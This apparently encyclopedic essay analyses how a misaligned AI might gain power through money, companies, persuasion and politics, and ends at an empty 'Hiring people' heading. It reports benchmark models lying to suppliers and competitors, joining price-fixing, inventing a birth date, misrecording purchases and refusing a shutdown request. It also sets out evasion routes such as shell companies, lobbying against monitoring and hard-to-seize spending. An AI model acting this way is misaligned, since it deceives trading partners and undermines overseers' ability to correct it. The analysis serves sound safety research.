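# Whether a misaligned AI could take power through human institutions, without weapons or physical chokepoints

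## Misuse, takeover and physical chokepoints

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains control that people can no longer take back. Some accounts of how this might happen involve weapons, while in others the system gains control through ordinary institutions. It earns money, pays people, runs companies, persuades voters and influences governments, all without handling anything dangerous. Two cases show how an institutional takeover would pose a different problem for safety planners than a weapon would.

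In 2025, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But a person who wants to make a dangerous pathogen also needs biological materials and laboratory equipment, and each purchase gives a supplier or an authority a chance to notice and refuse. These material barriers may still hold people back, but to an extent that is hard to assess, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of a large international review of the science.

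An AI system seeking lasting control over some part of human life would mostly need people to do as it asks, such as opening accounts, signing leases and approving budgets. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) sketch how this might happen with advanced AI systems that work as personal assistants. The assistants manipulate their users emotionally, feed them slanted information and take over more and more of their decisions, until they effectively control large corporations or other influential organisations. None of this requires a rare substance or a special machine, so there is no obvious physical chokepoint to guard. However, this is only a sketch, and the early sign of persuasive ability that Ngo and colleagues offer is far weaker than control of a corporation: many users feel romantic attachment to companion chatbots such as Replika.

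### Who the adversary is

The pathogen case is one of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system as a tool to do harm. The assistants are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable systems safe, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent.

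They draw the line there because the defences differ. Against a malicious user, a developer can test whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, restrict who can use it and watch for abuse. Restricting users does little about a misaligned model, because the model itself has the capability. Shah and colleagues instead propose training the model better and, if the training fails, treating it as an untrusted insider, with limited access and close monitoring. Real cases may combine misuse and misalignment. In their example, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The remedies can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

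A misaligned system has flawed goals, whereas an AI trader that loses money because it misjudged a stock has only made a bad forecast. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. Plenty of misalignment would still fall far short of a takeover. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, through a flaw in its goals, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. People in that town suffer, but the system is not trying to gain control of anything more or to stop engineers from fixing it. The worry about takeover concerns systems that would try to do these things. Carlsmith contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist being removed.

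### Takeover and disempowerment

Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it covers scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is broader than takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it, and only the active kind is a takeover. The two could be hard to tell apart from outside, because a firm that hands its purchasing to an AI system for its speed looks much like a firm whose AI system manoeuvred to get the job.

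In either case, the outcome to fear is disempowerment, in which people permanently lose the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not anyone dies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that this could happen to a humanity that survives and even prospers, and that it need not begin with a disaster. Their test is whether people still have a realistic way to regain that ability. If people can still replace the system and revise the arrangement, they have delegated a decision but have not yet lost the power to make it.

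Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, splits the idea into three:

- Domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power to make people do things they otherwise would not do.
- Incapacitation, where people lose the means to build a decent life, such as access to food, shelter and company.
- Disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

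The most direct threat from an AI that worked through institutions would be disenfranchisement, since people make most of those decisions through institutions. Bales also cautions that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

### Why an AI might seek power

An AI could seek power even if nobody gave it that goal. Ngo and colleagues use "goal" to mean that a system consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured outcome, which implies nothing about feelings. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, some intermediate aims help with almost any final aim. For example, a system built to cure a disease and one built to fill a warehouse would both do better with more money, more people willing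 to help, and nobody able to switch them off. Carlsmith gives a small example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world and rewarded them only for staying hidden or finding the hiders. The agents learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they got no reward for controlling the objects themselves. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

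Philosophers dispute how far the thesis reaches. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may find something useful and still not pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guaranteed escape, out of regard for other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe also requires that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, a much stronger premise for which Thorstad finds no good argument. Part of Thorstad's case is that language models understand morality well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why.

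That evidence is weak. A model's answer in a chat reveals little about what it would do over months with a budget and a staff, and Ngo and colleagues argue that a system can understand what people want without having learned to pursue it. Thorstad's point about degree is more convincing, and it matters particularly for institutions because the early steps of an institutional takeover would look like the modest pursuit of money that Thorstad admits to, such as hoping for a monthly salary. Only the later steps depend on the stronger premise.

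Tarsney (2025) takes an intermediate position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which models agents with random preferences. In the simplest version, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the position with more power. But many real choices can't be ranked this way. High office and a quiet private life each close off things that the other allows, and for such pairs the theory may give no prediction. It predicts much more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but may predict rather little in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and rivals push back. Carlsmith similarly observes that few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar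 cheque. A good deal therefore depends on how easily an AI could get power through institutions, which researchers can at least investigate.

### What makes a physical chokepoint

A harmful plan is easiest to stop if it has a bottleneck. A physical chokepoint is a scarce, observable material or facility that every version of a harmful plan must pass through. Five conditions make one worth guarding:

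1. Every version of the plan needs it, so a block leaves no way round.
2. It is scarce.
3. It is observable, so outsiders can keep track of where it is and where it goes.
4. Few suppliers control it, so a small number of agreements can cover most of the supply.
5. It has few innocent uses, so a request for it already calls for an explanation.

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in nuclear weapons, nearly meets all five conditions. Every nuclear weapon relies on an explosive chain reaction, and only a few of the hundreds of known kinds of atomic nucleus can sustain one, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Fissile material therefore meets the first condition and largely meets the second. Anyone who wants a bomb must produce or steal the material, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes as technically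 challenging for both states and terrorist groups. There are few suppliers because production requires specialised plants, and governments restrict exports of the technology.

The remaining two conditions hold less well. Instruments can detect the material only at fairly short range, as the National Academies also note, so inspectors depend heavily on accounting for known stocks. The material also has innocent uses, since power reactors run on fission too. But reactor operators are few and well known, and an inspector can ask each to account for what it holds.

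Judged against the same list, a bank transfer might be an important step in an AI's bid for power, such as a payment to a contractor or the purchase of a company. It is certainly observable, in one way more so than plutonium, because the bank records the sum, the date and both accounts, though not the purpose. Transfers only partly meet the criterion of control by few suppliers. Governments license banks and payment firms, but there are a great many of them, under many different authorities.

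The other three conditions are not met at all. Transfers are not scarce. The plan does not depend on any particular transfer, because an AI could take payment in another form, use somebody else's account, or persuade people to help for nothing. And nearly all transfers are innocent, which may be the biggest problem for anyone trying to detect a plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one transfer in a million is part of a takeover plan, and that a bank's screening catches 99 per cent of such transfers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Screening a million transfers would then produce about 10,000 false alarms and about one true one.

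This last failure has the same cause as instrumental convergence. Bales uses money as an example of power because it serves so many goals, and anything that does will have many innocent users. Plutonium serves very few goals, so anyone who asks for it will be expected to explain why. The materials for a pathogen fall between the two. The plan requires them, but hospitals and research laboratories buy similar supplies for good reasons.

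Banks have institutional checkpoints, which are rules or procedures, such as an identity check, that can stop or expose an actor inside an institution. It is less clear whether these checkpoints can serve the same purpose as a physical chokepoint.

### The institutional routes

Five routes to power run through institutions and need no special material. An AI could acquire money through trade, fraud or managing other people's funds. It could hire people to do what software cannot, including people who don't know who their employer is. It could own or control companies, which the law allows to own property, make contracts and sue. It could persuade people to want to do what it needs. And it could influence governments, which make the laws.

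These routes raise three questions. The first is whether they could lead to disempowerment, singly or together, or whether courts, auditors, rivals and voters would block them first. The second is whether anyone can guard them as states guard fissile material. The third is whether developers can measure in advance how well an AI system would use them, given that a common tool is the sandboxed test, which runs in a closed or simulated setting where nothing the system does has any outside effect.

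## What it means for an AI to gain power through institutions

Writing about AI takeover often fails to distinguish influence, power, capture and disempowerment. An AI system that a finance minister sometimes consults has power in the loose, everyday sense, as does one that nobody can remove from the ministry, but only the second is cause for alarm. To distinguish such cases, it helps to ask who could reverse the situation, what they would lose by doing so, and whether they know there is anything to reverse.

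### Influence, power, capture and disempowerment

Suppose a city's planning office uses an AI system to assess building applications, and a flaw in the system's goals makes it favour data centres over housing. The system has influence over the planners, who read its assessments and sometimes change their minds. Any planner can undo this influence with almost no effort by disregarding the next assessment, but a planner who hasn't noticed the slant has no reason to.

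Power is harder to undo. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, describing power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. The system would have power if planners who disagreed with it couldn't overrule it, perhaps because the office had dismissed everyone able to assess an application by hand. The city could hire new staff, but that would take months and a lot of money. The planners would probably know about the problem, because they would have tried to overrule the system and failed.

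Capture means that an institution comes to serve an actor it was meant to constrain, while keeping its outward form. Suppose the planning office also audits the system by reading reports the system writes about itself. The hearings still take place and an official still signs every permit. A court or the city council could correct this, possibly quite easily, but only after someone noticed the problem.

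A failure in one planning office could not cause disempowerment, because the council could close the office. Disempowerment would require similar failures in the council, the courts and the national government, until nobody could correct them without unacceptable losses, even if people knew about them.

An AI system's influence can also become power even if neither the system nor the people around it do anything new, because the influence gets harder to reverse over time. In the first year, the planners remember how to do the work themselves, but after ten years perhaps nobody does.

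A gain in power for an AI is not automatically a loss for people. Bales separates power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do things. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain too. The instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, so the step from "AIs will seek power" to "people will lose it" needs a further argument. Besides the motives already described, of wanting people's help and not wanting to be switched off, Bales suggests that an AI might take scarce resources, such as land. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at the same time, so people's loss of control need not mean that an AI has gained it.

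### Money, labour and social influence

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could help a misaligned system gain power. Several involve hacking, computing hardware or weapons, but three (money, human labour and social influence) overlap with the institutional routes already listed. Carlsmith adds that a system could gain a hold over people who have money, instead of earning or stealing it. It could recruit workers through promises of wealth or health, appeals to a moral cause, or blackmail. It could also lobby against monitoring, or spread enough mistrust that institutions respond badly to trouble.

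Unlike the other two, social influence can directly make an AI's power harder to reverse. A regulator can still act against a rich AI with many employees, but much less easily if the AI has persuaded the legislature not to fund the regulator.

Carlsmith gives the list partly to show the obstacles a system would face. How much money it could get depends on where it starts, how capable it is and who competes with it. It would have to hide from banks and governments, perhaps behind a shell company or by posing as a person. Its opponents would have their own AI tools, and other misaligned systems might have conflicting goals and interfere. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best organisations, which have many workers and good technology. The list comes from reasoning about what would be useful to a power-seeker, so it doesn't establish that any system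 can do these things.

A takeover could involve many AI systems that compete fiercely with one another and still leave people with no say in how the world is run. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have no say in it now, even though no single person rules the world. The systems could gain power mainly by selling things that people want to buy, rather than by sinister methods.

### A slow version and a sudden one

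In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tells a two-part story about how this might happen. The first part is slow. Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work, but no quick test shows whether they have helped Bob decide if Alice would bring about the society he wants. AI would make people much better at achieving easily measured goals, so society would get better at pursuing stand-ins for what it cares about. Police forces would reduce complaints, by suppressing them if necessary. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money was changing the world.

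For a while people could fix the measures as they went wrong. Eventually this too would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. Christiano doubts that there would be a clear point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind. The police force in this story is an example of capture, and the story ends in disempowerment, but it doesn't require any AI to seek power.

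The second part adds systems that do seek influence. Training rewards good performance, and a system that wanted influence for its own purposes would perform well so that people would rely on it. Rewarding systems for seeming straightforward would not fix this, because seeming straightforward would then be the best way to gain influence. Early on, these systems would earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that more people consulted them. Occasionally one would misbehave, as when an automated company runs off with the money. If people handled the small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that scared them into doing more. Eventually society would be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together, and from then on the systems would have less reason to behave. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures.

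Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which leaders of heavily automated governments give an order one day and nothing happens. Similar "bloodless revolutions" could happen through legal means or deception. Of these endings, this is the closest to an institutional takeover, though the example of the ignored order involves an automated military, so force still plays a part. A purely institutional takeover would be harder because the soldiers and police would still be human and would have to keep obeying officials whose decisions an AI controlled.

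The likelihood of any of this depends on how often training produces AIs that seek influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often it would, but he finds it very plausible that such AIs would appear by default. He also says that any precise version of the story is bound to be unlikely.

### Human plotters, drift and open persuasion

A small group of people using AI to seize power for itself can look much like an AI takeover from outside. Stead and Hobbs count this as an extreme risk when the group disempowers a majority of people and entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. Most of the victims would be no better off than under an AI takeover. The two cases differ in whose goals prevail. As a rough test, the group holds the power if it could switch off its AI systems and replace them with others that served it equally well. Otherwise, it may have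 less control than it thinks.

In another scenario, people lose control gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue, in an abstract quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking, as machines become more competitive than people in almost every role. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes this kind of delegation to competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions. Trying to catch a scheming AI would not help in this scenario, because there isn't one. An institutional takeover could still begin this way, if a misaligned system used positions that people had already handed over for ordinary commercial reasons.

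A third related idea is that an AI with strange values might do better to promote them openly. Katja Grace suggests this in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, whereas discussions of takeover often assume that such an AI would hide its values until it was strong enough to win. Grace imagines a system that wants there to be red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design an appealing flag, start a slang word or make videos, and the pattern could then spread as human tastes changed. Taking over 1 per cent of the world might be worth roughly 1 per cent of the future, so a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking everything would do ten times better by securing the 1 per cent.

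If Grace is right, people would have warning of many such systems, and there might be less scheming to worry about. The red stripes would do little harm, but one reader replied that a system that wanted people to spend all their time on stripes would be worse. Grace accepts that people could at worst lose everything of value before any AI was near taking over the world. Some of the suggested methods are also not open. For example, a system that talks to billions of people could take its values for granted in conversation, or imply that the elite already hold them. People can't easily argue with an assumption they haven't noticed. Grace offers this as a thought rather than a worked-out theory, and it is most useful as a reminder that influence over values can be large without amounting to control.

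### Three hard cases

**The honest firm.** An AI-run company makes good products, pays its taxes and becomes enormously rich. Something like an early version of this company already exists. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who has unsupervised AI agents handle market research, product design and the investor pitch. The company gains a great deal of power-to as it grows, but it has not taken over anything, because customers can still go elsewhere and a court can still break it up.

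That would change if the customers had nowhere else to go, or if the government could no longer pay its bills without the company's taxes. Whether the company would go that far depends on what Bales calls the scope of its goals. A system that aims to fill this year's orders has little use for control over civilisation, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, for ever, might treat even slight interference as a threat. Their accounts could be identical for years, so anyone trying to tell the two systems apart would need other evidence.

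If every minister in a government follows the same AI adviser, it may have power over them, not just influence, even though any of them could dismiss it tomorrow. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) argues that being free to ignore advice in a single exchange doesn't make a person safe over the whole relationship. For example, someone who starts using an assistant for driving directions checks them at first, stops because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone, though their goals haven't changed. In Oberman's mathematical model, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice grows with use and fades with disuse, and the adviser's messages affect how fast it grows. An adviser rewarded for approval can therefore gain by making people depend on it.

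Oberman measures people's power by what they could still secure for themselves whatever the adviser said. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if they are at someone else's mercy, even if that person never takes advantage of it. By that standard, the ministers lose power before the adviser misleads them. But the model covers only one person and one adviser, and it leaves out the possibility that the person uses advice to form a different plan. A cabinet also has civil servants and an opposition keen to point out its mistakes. If the ministers couldn't govern for a month without the adviser, it has power rather than just influence, and their right to dismiss it is worth much less than it appears.

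**The movement with a hidden founder.** An AI starts a political movement by writing its manifesto and recruiting the first members under false names. The movement's leaders are sincere and don't know that an AI founded it. If the AI then withdraws, it has had influence, as a dead founder has, but the leaders are free to change the movement's direction. If it keeps supplying the money and choosing the candidates, it has power over the movement, and the people best placed to end that power don't know it exists. Capture requires an institution that was set up to constrain AI, so this would become capture if members went on to run the agency that regulates AI systems and did what the AI preferred.

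Exposure might not settle the matter. Some members would leave in disgust, but others might reply that they had read the manifesto, thought it over and agreed with it. If their agreement was real, it would be hard to say what people had lost, apart from the chance to take the author's motives into account. I doubt that any definition of power can resolve this.

### Whether lawful power could be harmless

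Some people think that AIs may well come to hold most of the world's power and that this need not be a catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for this view in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). Hanson argues that someone choosing a country to retire to would look for low prices and safety from theft and violence, rather than study the inhabitants' answers to a survey of values, and that people should think about future robots the same way. While robots are roughly as capable as people, they should be law-abiding enough to trade with. Once they are far more capable, people would resemble pensioners, living off their property in a rich and strange society. A shared legal system would protect people because, if robots rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they have a reason not to break it. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that trade,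 contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who differ greatly.

Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that the classic case for catastrophe assumes an AI could take over very easily. If it couldn't, it would have to weigh the risk of failure against its best peaceful alternative. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett says he thinks that alternative could be very good. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal, could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips. Bales likewise notes that force invites retaliation, and that nations often get more from trade than from war.

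Peaceful accumulation can be an alternative to takeover, as this argument holds, but it can also be the first stage of one. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values complete control at 100, a lawful fortune at 60 and a failed takeover at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, so at 10 per cent it trades. But the fortune also buys lobbyists and makes people dependent on the AI. If its chance of success rises to 70 per cent, takeover becomes the better choice, unless the lawful fortune has meanwhile become worth more than 70.

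The argument also depends on AIs obeying the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which sets out a research programme for building law-abiding AI, notes that some systems have already engaged in insider trading. Even perfect obedience may not be enough, because laws change. Kolt expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, and also to help write, interpret and enforce the law. Laws are a much weaker control on an AI that helped write them. Hanson conceded a similar problem, that a democracy might worry about large numbers of newcomers voting to overturn the law under which it prospered.

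Lawful steps can also become impossible to reverse without any change in the law. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagines people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, people have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce is powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. This could happen even if every contract along the way were valid.

Barnett would reply that a peaceful transfer of power is not very bad in itself. If robots that behaved and felt exactly as people do, but were made of silicon, came to own most of the world's wealth by honest work, it would be hard to say what was wrong with that. The example is persuasive about those robots, but it assumes they have feelings and interests that count, which is what people would most need to find out about real AI systems. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may turn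 out to be right if people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. Millions of separate lawful transactions are not such a choice, because each buyer and employer agrees only to a small part of the result.

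## Acquiring money

The law does not treat software as a person that can hold property, so an AI system cannot own money. Whatever it earns belongs on paper to a user, an employer or a company. But an AI can control money it doesn't own, if it decides in practice where the money goes and nobody overrules it. It could come to do so in several ways, and each needs something different from people:

- Trade needs suppliers, customers and a payment firm that will open an account in somebody's name.
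- Paid work, such as translation or programming, needs very little capital, but it does need clients who either accept an AI or believe they have hired a person.
- Investment needs money to start with. An AI could use its earlier earnings or manage other people's savings, in which case the savers can usually take their money back.
- Gifts need people who like the AI, or its cause, enough to donate.
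- Fraud needs victims, and also a way to move the proceeds before anyone notices.

Whichever method the AI used, most of the money would arrive in a bank account, and the bank would want to know which person or company owned the account.

Most evidence on how well AI systems make money is about trade, because researchers can put a system in charge of a small shop and read the accounts.

### A simulated vending machine

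The best-known test of whether an AI can make money is *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which the AI runs a vending machine. Petersson (2025) considers the test relevant to safety because an AI would have to acquire capital in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios. In early results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

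In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current and harder version of Andon Labs' benchmark, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

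In Vending-Bench 2, AI models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that in November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon finished with $16,484, GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, and Claude Fable 5.2 in twelfth place with $9,628. Before Gemini 4 Carbon appeared, the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the best model earns about a quarter of that.

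Some models reached their scores partly by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. In another run, it asked its supplier for a discount, was refused, and then told a competitor that it was already paying the discounted prices. The competitor matched them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. But GPT-6 Astra scored higher than any of these models and, as far as Andon Labs saw, never lied, so a high score does not require dishonesty. The instructions tell the models that only their final bank balance counts, so the lies show that some systems will deceive people for money when told to maximise it, not that they want money for purposes of their own.

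### Real shops

Andon Labs also helped set up real shops. In 2025 it worked with the AI company Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

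Other machines did little better. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. They took more than $14,000 in sales, but none of the AI agents running them made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff stepped in regularly. One agent offered customers $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. In another case, people copied an Andon employee's profile on the office messaging system and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. They never got the laptops, because a human had to approve each purchase.

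Claudius improved later in the year. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, in which weeks of negative profit margins largely disappeared. Better tools helped, including a stock list that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and so did a rule that it must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. An AI manager called Seymour Cash helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

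The improved shop was still easy to exploit. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists try it, they talked the agent into cutting every price to zero and giving away a PlayStation 5, and the business ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson thought people could not run the original vending machine much better than the AI did. The article also describes another Andon agent, Vendo, which lost track of orders when about 25 journalists all made requests. Vendo also recorded items as bought when they weren't. Larger businesses have proved harder. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI, was losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*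 (2026).

The agents showed little sign of wanting power for its own sake. Andon Labs found that they tried to enter new markets and win customers, as any business might, but did not refuse maintenance or resist being shut down. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that sells cars for a dollar is unlikely to be planning far ahead. Vendo did refuse a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a human. But it had also refused a request backed by a forged letter, so it may have been ignoring customers who had no authority over it.

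### Why simulated profits exceed real ones

In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think of their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results from December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Andon supplied bank accounts, debit cards and a way to take payments. All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs. Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little, though it sold nothing.

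Fable turned $500 into $9,628 in the simulation but lost an average of $203 on each real business. The short time is one of several reasons for this gap, since few new businesses of any kind recover their advertising costs in three days.

The simulation provides customers, using a formula to determine how many people buy a drink given the price, the weather and the day of the week. The real businesses had to find buyers, which they did only through Google advertisements. Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people.

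The office shops had plenty of customers, but many of them tried to cheat, and on most days staff at each site made several attempts to trick the agents. Anthropic suspects that the agents gave in because they were trained to be helpful, so they made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The agents would probably lose less in an ordinary shop, where few customers try to cheat. But an AI that held a large sum would also attract determined thieves.

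The real businesses also faced rules that the simulation leaves out. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, but Neon made one up twice. A misaligned system might be willing to accept the terms and lie on the forms, so tests of well-behaved models could understate what it would earn, and a date-of-birth field may do little to stop it.

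Simulated scores can also be too low. Fable identified Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled details from its paper. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly and paid about 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. 新智元 notes that Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result.

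Together, the tests suggest that AI systems in late 2026 can run a small shop under supervision but can't yet build a profitable business from nothing. That may change quickly, since Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year.

### From a million dollars to a billion

Suppose that a much more capable system controls $1 million and can double it every six months. It would have $4 million after one year, $64 million after three, and just over $1 billion after five. Within 14 years it would have more than the world's annual output, so the doubling must stop at some point.

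A misaligned AI would probably run out of profitable opportunities before anything else stopped it. Gemini 4 Carbon multiplied its $500 by 33 in a simulated year, which is about five doublings. With $1 million and the same vending machine, it would probably have made about the same profit, a return of less than 2 per cent, because only so many people walk past. To keep doubling its money, an AI would have to keep finding larger markets. In the last six months of a five-year period, it would need to make $512 million, as much as it had accumulated in the previous four and a half years.

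Competition would also reduce the AI's earnings. In a version of Vending-Bench where models run vending machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, compared with $14,428 when it had the location to itself. Some rivals would be AI systems with the same skills, since anyone can rent a released model, and GPT-6 Sol cost only $104 in fees for a simulated year. A system that its developer hadn't yet released might have an advantage for six months or a year, long enough for one or two doublings. But rivals sometimes collude instead of competing. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games against other models, although Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

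Tax and banking authorities are another obstacle. If the system paid 25 per cent tax on its gains every six months, it would finish with about $270 million instead of $1 billion. Not paying would give the authorities a reason to investigate. If it paid no tax but faced a 10 per cent chance in every six-month period of a bank or court freezing everything, its chance of lasting five years would be 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent. The average result would still be about $357 million, so an AI that cared only about averages might take the gamble. But about two attempts in three would end with nothing, and the risk would probably rise as the sums grew.

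None of this makes acquiring $1 billion impossible. People have built billion-dollar companies in five years, but usually by raising money from investors, which required persuading them and answering their questions.

### What a billion dollars would buy

A billion dollars is small compared with a large company's revenue. Walmart takes in more than $680 billion a year, or about a billion dollars every half day. The largest AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars each, so an AI that wanted to build its own frontier computing would need far more than a billion, as well as land, electricity and chips.

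Renting computing power is much cheaper. A simulated year of GPT-6 Sol running a vending machine costs $104, so $1 billion would pay for more than nine million of them. An AI could use that much computing to run copies of itself or other models, at least until the company selling access cut it off.

The money would have the most effect in politics. Companies and other groups spend more than $4 billion a year lobbying the US federal government, and $1 billion would match about a fifth of that for one year. It would not necessarily buy a fifth of the influence, but $1 billion is a very small sum by Walmart's standards, and it could make its owner one of the biggest spenders in Washington.

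### Whether wealth becomes control

The main reason to doubt that wealth would give an AI control is that wealth depends on other people's cooperation. A bank balance is an entry in a bank's records, and a court can order the bank to freeze it. States can go much further. Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, in 2003, and his oil company, Yukos, was soon broken up. None of the world's more than 3,000 billionaires comes close to ruling it, partly because they limit one another's power.

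An AI that kept its money in an account under a person's name could not sue to recover it if that person took it. Cryptocurrency would help somewhat, since anyone who knows the secret key can spend the coins without a bank. But most landlords and employees want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert large sums generally check identities. The companies that issue the main dollar-linked tokens can also freeze them.

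On the other hand, courts in most countries need a reason to take someone's property, and an AI that worked through honest firms might never give them one. It could also divide the money among many owners, so that it would lose little if one account were seized. If it used the money for wages, loans and research grants, many people would come to rely on those payments and would object if the authorities stopped them. In 2008, several governments rescued banks they were furious with, because letting them fail would have hurt too many other people.

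Khodorkovsky's case shows that a fortune offers little protection from a state determined to take it. But the Russian state knew who owned the fortune, whereas a state acting against an AI might first have to convince people that the AI existed. An AI's best chance would be to spend the money on things that a court order could not easily undo, before anyone realised that the AI controlled it. Money alone therefore seems unlikely to give an AI lasting control, and the harder part would be winning the loyalty, or at least the dependence, of the people it paid.

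## Hiring people

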